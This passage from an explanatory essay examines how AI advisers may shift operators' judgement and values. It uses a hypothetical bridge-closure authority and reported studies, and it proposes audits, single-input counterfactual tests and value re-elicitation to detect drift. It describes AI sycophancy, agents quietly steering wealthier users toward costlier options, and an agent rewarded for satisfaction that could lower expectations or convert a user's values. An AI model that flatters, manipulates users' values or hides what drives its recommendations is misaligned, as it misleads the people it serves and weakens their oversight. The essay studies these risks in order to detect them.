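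In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different people may have started sending ratings, or users may have come to trust the AI more. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward the behaviour that worries the researchers, though some users may like having decisions made for them.

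Flattery may have a similar effect. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that M. Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. People flattered by an AI became less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, and they trusted and preferred that AI more.

### How to detect and correct drift

The simplest precaution is for operators to write down their own estimate before they see the AI's. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after noting his own thoughts. But operators' judgement can still drift, as it did in the face experiment, where people also answered first. The authority needs something to compare the notes with, such as estimates from before operators began using the AI or from colleagues who do not use it. If operators used to disagree with the AI on 30 days in 1,000 and now never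 do, somebody should find out why.

Auditors can open the full evidence for a random sample of past decisions. Suppose that the authority closed 50 bridges in the 1,000 days, 30 of them doubtful closures with a risk of 3% and 20 with a risk above 5%. A sample of five decisions from all 1,000 days would have only a 14% chance of including a doubtful closure, while a sample of five closures would have a 99% chance. The auditors should still examine some bridges that stayed open, because an AI that gave too little weight to collapses would leave dangerous bridges open.

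The auditors also have to judge the evidence without seeing the recommendation, and preferably without having worked with the AI. If they put the risk at 8%, the operator was right to close the bridge. If they put it at 3%, they can ask the operator how bad a collapse would be. If the operator still says 100, they have been following the AI's weighing. If the answer is now 500, their values have changed. A single closure is weak evidence, because few engineers can reliably tell 3% from 5%, but a pattern across many closures would be informative.

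### Changing one hidden input

Auditors can test the AI more directly by changing only one piece of information. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, did this in 325,000 trials with 13 AI models acting as personal agents. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex asked for the same kind of thing, such as a flight from Denver to Chicago, and each agent chose from the same 200 options. The agents could look up Alex's profile or read Alex's email.

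Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was $198 for a flight and $284 a month for health insurance. A wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat, so this is not necessarily a fault. But some of the difference remained when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. The models rarely mentioned considering anything besides price.

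No user could have discovered this from their own results. A wealthy Alex sees a flight and a price that both seem plausible, much as the operator sees a plausible closure. The pattern appears only when someone compares the results of two users who differ in a single respect.

Priyanshu and colleagues used the same method to test remedies. Blocking the agents' access to financial information removed most of the gap, but blocking other information usually did not. When they hid users' jobs from GPT-5.5, its gap for insurance grew by 40%. Giving the agents a maximum price in dollars worked better than using the word "cheapest", and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models. A road authority could similarly give its AI a threshold of 5% instead of telling it to be reasonably cautious.

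The users were synthetic and either clearly rich or clearly poor, so the gaps may be smaller for real people. For the bridges, auditors could keep the gauge readings the same and change only whether the road serves a wealthy district, or whether a newspaper has recently criticised the authority. If the advice changes, it was influenced by something that should not affect the risk. Like the audits of X-ray programs, this test can find only the influences that someone thinks to check.

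Auditors can also keep a fixed set of old cases and give them to every new version of the AI, and to the operators once a year. If the AI's answers change, retraining has changed how it weighs the same evidence. The operators' answers may change because of learning, habit or a shift in values, so the authority has to ask why.

### Asking people again what they value

The authority can ask operators how many week-long closures they would accept to prevent one collapse. This is better than an open question such as "Are you happy with our closures?", which would mostly measure habit. An operator with a threshold of 5% should answer 20, and one who has adopted the AI's threshold of 1% should answer 100. If an operator's answer has changed, the authority can show them their old answer and the advice they received in between, and ask which answer they stand by.

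This cannot settle every case, since Bob the believer would keep his new answer. But it gives people a chance to reject a change they had not noticed. If they do, the authority can reset the AI's threshold and train the next version on judgements that people made without its help. The authority should also ask the drivers who use the bridges, because they have to take the detours and the AI has not been advising them.

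### When the AI keeps track of people's values

Asking once a year leaves long gaps. An AI that kept learning what its operators value and showing them what it had understood could correct mistakes much sooner. Yuan, Gao and colleagues tested such a two-way exchange in a computer game with 135 players (*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, 2022). Each player commanded three robot scouts that had to cross a dangerous map. The scouts could see the ground near them. The player saw only what they reported, but knew how much weight the mission gave to saving time, exploring, collecting resources and investigating suspicious devices.

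The scouts proposed moves and learned the weights by seeing which proposals the player accepted. One group of players saw only the proposals. Another also saw a short reason for each, and a third saw a fuller account of what the scouts would gain and give up. By the end, the correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking was 0.2 without reasons, 0.4 with short reasons and 0.5 with the fuller account. The scouts therefore put roughly 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order.

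Players who saw the scouts' reasons, especially full ones, also got better at guessing which goals the scouts thought were important, while players who saw only proposals did not. Trust did not differ between the groups, which suggests that the explanations helped players understand the scouts rather than just making them more agreeable. With such an exchange, the bridge operator might learn in the first weeks that the AI counts a collapse as 500.

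The game leaves out the conditions that make drift a hard problem. Yuan and colleagues assigned the weights and kept them fixed, so the scouts could not change what the players valued. The scouts also had no aims of their own and always reached their destination. A player could accept their explanations without checking them, which an operator whose adviser may be misaligned cannot do.

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent for people who change. It would estimate a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction from cues such as posture and spoken feedback. Its reward would depend on the task and the person's satisfaction, and it would choose actions partly for their effect on the person. For example, a robot that detects a loss of trust might slow down to regain it. The evidence so far is a small case study in which observers could generally tell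 whether a student had been told to drive a robot competently or incompetently.

Tsoi and colleagues recognise that an agent that can influence a person for the better can use the same means to influence them for the worse, a danger they call influential inseparability. They argue that every agent influences people anyway, and that designers can only limit an influence they have modelled. They suggest safeguards, such as capping how fast an agent may change someone's trust, which nobody has built yet.

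Their reply is a good argument for measuring influence, but a much weaker one for rewarding an agent according to the result. Tsoi and colleagues note that satisfaction depends on expectations, and that an agent might sometimes exceed low expectations to create a pleasant surprise. An agent rewarded for satisfaction would also have a reason to lower expectations first. Bob's AI had the same kind of incentive, and a cap on the speed of change would only make it convert him more slowly.

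A safer design would let operators see and correct the AI's current estimate of their weights, as the scouts' explanations helped players to do, while keeping its training reward independent of their satisfaction. Someone with no stake in the AI's ratings would ask the operators what they value and compare the answers with earlier ones. The AI could still influence the operators, as any adviser does, but making them easier to please would not increase its reward.
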